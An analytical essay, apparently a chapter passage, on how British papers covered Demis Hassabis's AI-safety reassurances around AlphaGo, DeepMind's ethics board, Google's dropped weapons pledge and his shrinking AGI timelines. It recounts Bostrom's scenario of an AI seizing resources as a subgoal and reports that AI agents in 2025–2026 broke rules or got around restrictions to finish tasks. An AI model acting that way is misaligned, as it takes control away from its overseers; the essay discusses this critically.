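AlphaGo is the best reason not to state Russell's argument too simply. It was extremely competent at pursuing its goal, yet it threatened nobody. Its goal concerned only the stones on a board, and it could only choose where to place the next one. It could not learn that someone might unplug it, let alone prevent it. A competent system with a goal becomes dangerous when it can also understand and affect the wider world, which is why Russell singled out systems connected to the internet. AlphaGo did show, however, that a program can defeat one of the best human players without feeling anything about the game.

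## How Hassabis's statements on safety were presented

The Observer gave Hassabis the most room to talk about safety in a profile published online on Tuesday 16 February, three weeks before the match. *The superhero of artificial intelligence* (Burton-Hill, 2016) drew on three interviews with him over eight months, so the first must have taken place before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. The British Go Association lists the profile under the Guardian's website, but *Demis Hassabis* (Pablo), a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the Observer, which shared that site.

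### An admiring portrait with doubts in it

The profile's title is a question about whether "this genius" can keep AI in check, and its summary describes Hassabis as the leader of Google's project to build software "more powerful than the human brain". Both encourage readers to treat safety as a question about one man's character. Profiles naturally focus on character, but it is a poor basis for judging a technology, because a brilliant and honest founder can still lose control of his company or misjudge how a system will behave.

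Hassabis told Burton-Hill that human-level AI was "decades away". He said designers would have to specify a system's goals correctly and keep them stable, but that a system that found its own means to a goal "doesn't create its own goal". He thought critics from outside the field misunderstood it. He also said that the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google barred military use of its technology, and that Google had an ethics board, which had to stay private for now.

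Burton-Hill cites Bostrom and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, in support of Hassabis. Bostrom's support counts for more than an ordinary admirer's because he has warned about superintelligence himself. Shanahan did not work for DeepMind at the time but later joined it.

The doubts come from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and an early investor in DeepMind, and from a 2011 interview in which Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, said that human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. The remark sounds worse on its own than he meant, because he was distinguishing extinction soon after human-level AI from extinction at some point in the next million years. But he also put the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI, if people built it badly, at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that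 nobody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

Hassabis's complaint about outsiders has some basis, but it doesn't apply to Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, or to Russell. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) studied warnings about AI by famous intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs between 2014 and 2018, and considered their knowledge of the subject questionable, however distinguished they were in other fields. This could apply to Musk or the physicist Stephen Hawking.

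The profile ends with Hawking, who had warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race. Hassabis recalls a long meeting at which Hawking wished him luck, but not too much of it. The joke conveys a little of Hawking's doubt, but readers hear it from Hassabis. Still, Burton-Hill's phrase "relentlessly reassuring" suggests that she noticed how much reassurance she was getting.

### Fixed goals and harmful means

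Hassabis's distinction between goals and means needs the most scrutiny because it sounds like a technical guarantee. It accurately describes AlphaGo, which never replaced the goal of winning with another, but AlphaGo's only means were moves on the board.

Bostrom had already published an example of what could happen with a system that had greater means. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* recounts the scenario, in which someone gives an AI the final goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. To do this, the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the people who wanted the answer. It never creates a goal of its own, since acquiring hardware is only a subgoal, of the kind Russell had described in 2014. GiveWell notes that the scenario is highly simplified, but it shows that Hassabis's statement could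 be true of a catastrophic system.

Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, made the same point without referring to the solar system. They located the risk in deploying an optimisation process "more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". Humans choose the objectives in this account too, so that alone can't make the system safe.

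Hassabis's requirement that designers specify the goal correctly is much more useful. But then all the safety comes from the specification, and saying that the system doesn't create its own goal adds nothing. Stability helps only if the goal is right, since people will struggle to correct a stable wrong goal.

DeepMind's researchers evidently thought the problem was unsolved. Fortune (2017) reported in December of that year that they had designed tests to check whether an algorithm pursuing a goal set by its creator could stray from safe behaviour. They were looking for ways to turn off an AI that became dangerous, prevent unintended side effects of its main task, and make sure it could adapt when conditions differed from those in training. The first two would hardly need research if a fixed goal were enough to keep an AI safe. In tests and some real incidents in 2025 and 2026, AI agents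 working towards goals that people had given them broke rules or got around restrictions because doing so helped them finish.

### What Hassabis talked about during the match

Alex Hern interviewed Hassabis for the Guardian on the eve of the match. The published text covers AlphaGo's training, possible products, uses in science and the fact that DeepMind had not yet found a limit to the program's performance, but not safety. This doesn't show that Hassabis avoided the subject, since Hern may have asked about it and left out the answer. Still, the discussion of AlphaGo's limits was an obvious place to raise safety. Hassabis had just told the Observer's readers that human-level AI was decades away, and someone who read both pieces might have wondered how DeepMind would know when a more general system was getting close to that level.

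In the Observer, Robin McKie reported Hassabis as saying that Lee's defeat was no loss for humanity. This offered reassurance about pride but had little to do with the dangers Burton-Hill had asked about. It fits a pattern that Bory (2019) identified in *Deep new*, which compares the stories around Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Bory argued that DeepMind and the media promoted AlphaGo as a transparent form of AI with which people could have a cooperative and fruitful relationship. That description suits Hassabis's statements better than it suits the two papers' coverage. The Guardian's "defeats human" headline did not suggest cooperation, Naughton had complained that AlphaGo could not explain its moves, and Millar used Hassabis's surprise at the program as evidence of danger.

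Reporters depended heavily on DeepMind, which had built the program and employed the people who could explain it. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a later study by Brennen and Nielsen of eight months of reporting in six UK outlets, found that British coverage of AI relied on companies in general. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release on the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on governments. About one article in eight mentioned Musk, who is also one of the doubters in Burton-Hill's profile.

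The study is only indirect evidence about the AlphaGo coverage, because its sample comes from well after the match. Brennen's list of outlets, in the announcement of a talk on the research, includes the Guardian but not the Observer. Left-leaning outlets also gave more attention to ethics. The Guardian's editorial and Millar's essay gave readers of the two papers arguments that drew little on DeepMind. The news reports and Hern's interview resemble the later pattern more closely.

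In his blog post *How our view of AI is skewed by industry hype*, Naughton called the study "really valuable". His January 2016 column had already treated a company's reassurance with much less respect than the profile did. He described an audience in Cambridge that laughed when Hassabis answered a question about the dangers by pointing to the ethics committee. The committee might still do its job, but Naughton let readers see how people who were free to doubt the answer reacted to it.

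### What happened to the ethics board

According to 9to5Google's summary of an investigation by 1843, The Economist's magazine, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The public did not know who sat on the board. Hal Hodson's article for 1843, *DeepMind and Google*, quotes Hassabis telling the Observer that he expected AGI to master cancer, climate change, energy, genomics and macroeconomics, among other things.

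The board had apparently run into trouble before the profile came out. *Book review*, an online essay about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, quotes the book's account of a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX, where Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans. Hassabis believed they then double-crossed him by using what they had heard to help start OpenAI, a rival laboratory. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, two months before the profile appeared.

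This is Hassabis's account, and Musk had other reasons to distrust Google, including Larry Page's view that it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. But if the account is right, Musk had inside knowledge of the board, and his doubts deserved more weight than those of an outside celebrity. Hassabis would also have had a commercial reason for wanting privacy, whatever his other reasons.

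DeepMind's managers kept seeking more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Singh (2021) wrote in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI team, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge.

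The Cambridge audience was right to doubt the committee, though Hassabis may have been sincere. He and his colleagues seem to have negotiated for years for real independence, but Alphabet owned DeepMind and could refuse. He has since proposed a standards body to evaluate whether AI models are dangerous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the proposal included no plan for what to do once models are dangerous.

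### The promise about military use

The military ban that Hassabis described to Burton-Hill came from the 2014 sale and covered DeepMind's technology. Google made a broader promise in 2018, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google removed that wording from its AI principles.

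Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-wrote the blog post that presented the new principles. Fortune (2025) quoted their view that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Senator Markey's office complained in a letter to Google that the post barely acknowledged the change, coming closest with a vague commitment to pursue AI responsibly.

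The terms of the sale applied to DeepMind, which by 2025 had merged into a larger unit, and Google's general principles were a separate document, so the 2025 change does not prove that Google broke those terms. But a reader of the profile would reasonably have taken the ban as a lasting limit on what Google could do. Nine years after the profile, Hassabis, who had offered the ban as reassurance, was helping to explain principles that no longer ruled out weapons.

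### From "decades away" to a few years

The Guardian interviewed Hassabis again in August 2025, at DeepMind's offices in London. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Hassabis expected a change ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. He also thought AGI could arrive in five to ten years. PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims, saying AGI could be here* called this forecast "perhaps all too optimistic". By May 2026 he had shortened it to four years or even sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), and in his Wall Street Journal interview that October he said two or three.

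| When Hassabis spoke | His forecast for human-level AI or AGI | Years this implies |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | "Decades away" | 2036 or later |
| August 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2026 | Four years or sooner | 2030 or earlier |
| October 2026 | Two or three years | 2028 or 2029 |

A looser definition of AGI doesn't seem to explain the change. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis said he had always meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought the systems of the time were not close to AGI, because they were inconsistent and could not yet come up with a deep new conjecture.

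Hassabis has also said that his view never changed, though there would be nothing wrong with changing a forecast after ten years of rapid progress. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he told the podcast 20VC that there was a very good chance of AGI within five years, and that this matched Legg's 2010 prediction that it would take twenty years. "I think we're pretty much on track," he said. Legg's prediction implied a date of 2030, which was only 14 years away when the Observer published "decades away".

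The two accounts conflict. Either Hassabis gave the Observer a later date than he expected, or he was less convinced by Legg's prediction in 2016 than he now remembers. In a note to staff, Hassabis (2023) recalled that when DeepMind started in 2010, "many people" thought general AI was science fiction and decades away, but he didn't mention that he had called it decades away himself in 2016.

Legg's figures from 2011 allow a more charitable reading. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, so "decades away" was within his range. A company head might well prefer the later part of such a range when talking to a newspaper, since a late date is the cautious choice when promising a product. But the early date matters when considering a danger, and on Legg's figures there was an even chance of human-level AI within about 12 years of the profile.

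Hassabis's tone has changed over time. Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that in November 2022 Hassabis criticised people inside the field, comparing some of them to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". By June 2026, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted regulation quick enough to keep up. Legg had raised a similar worry in the 2011 interview. He said that by the time mainstream researchers started to take the risk seriously, large companies or governments might be secretly panicking, which could set off an arms race.
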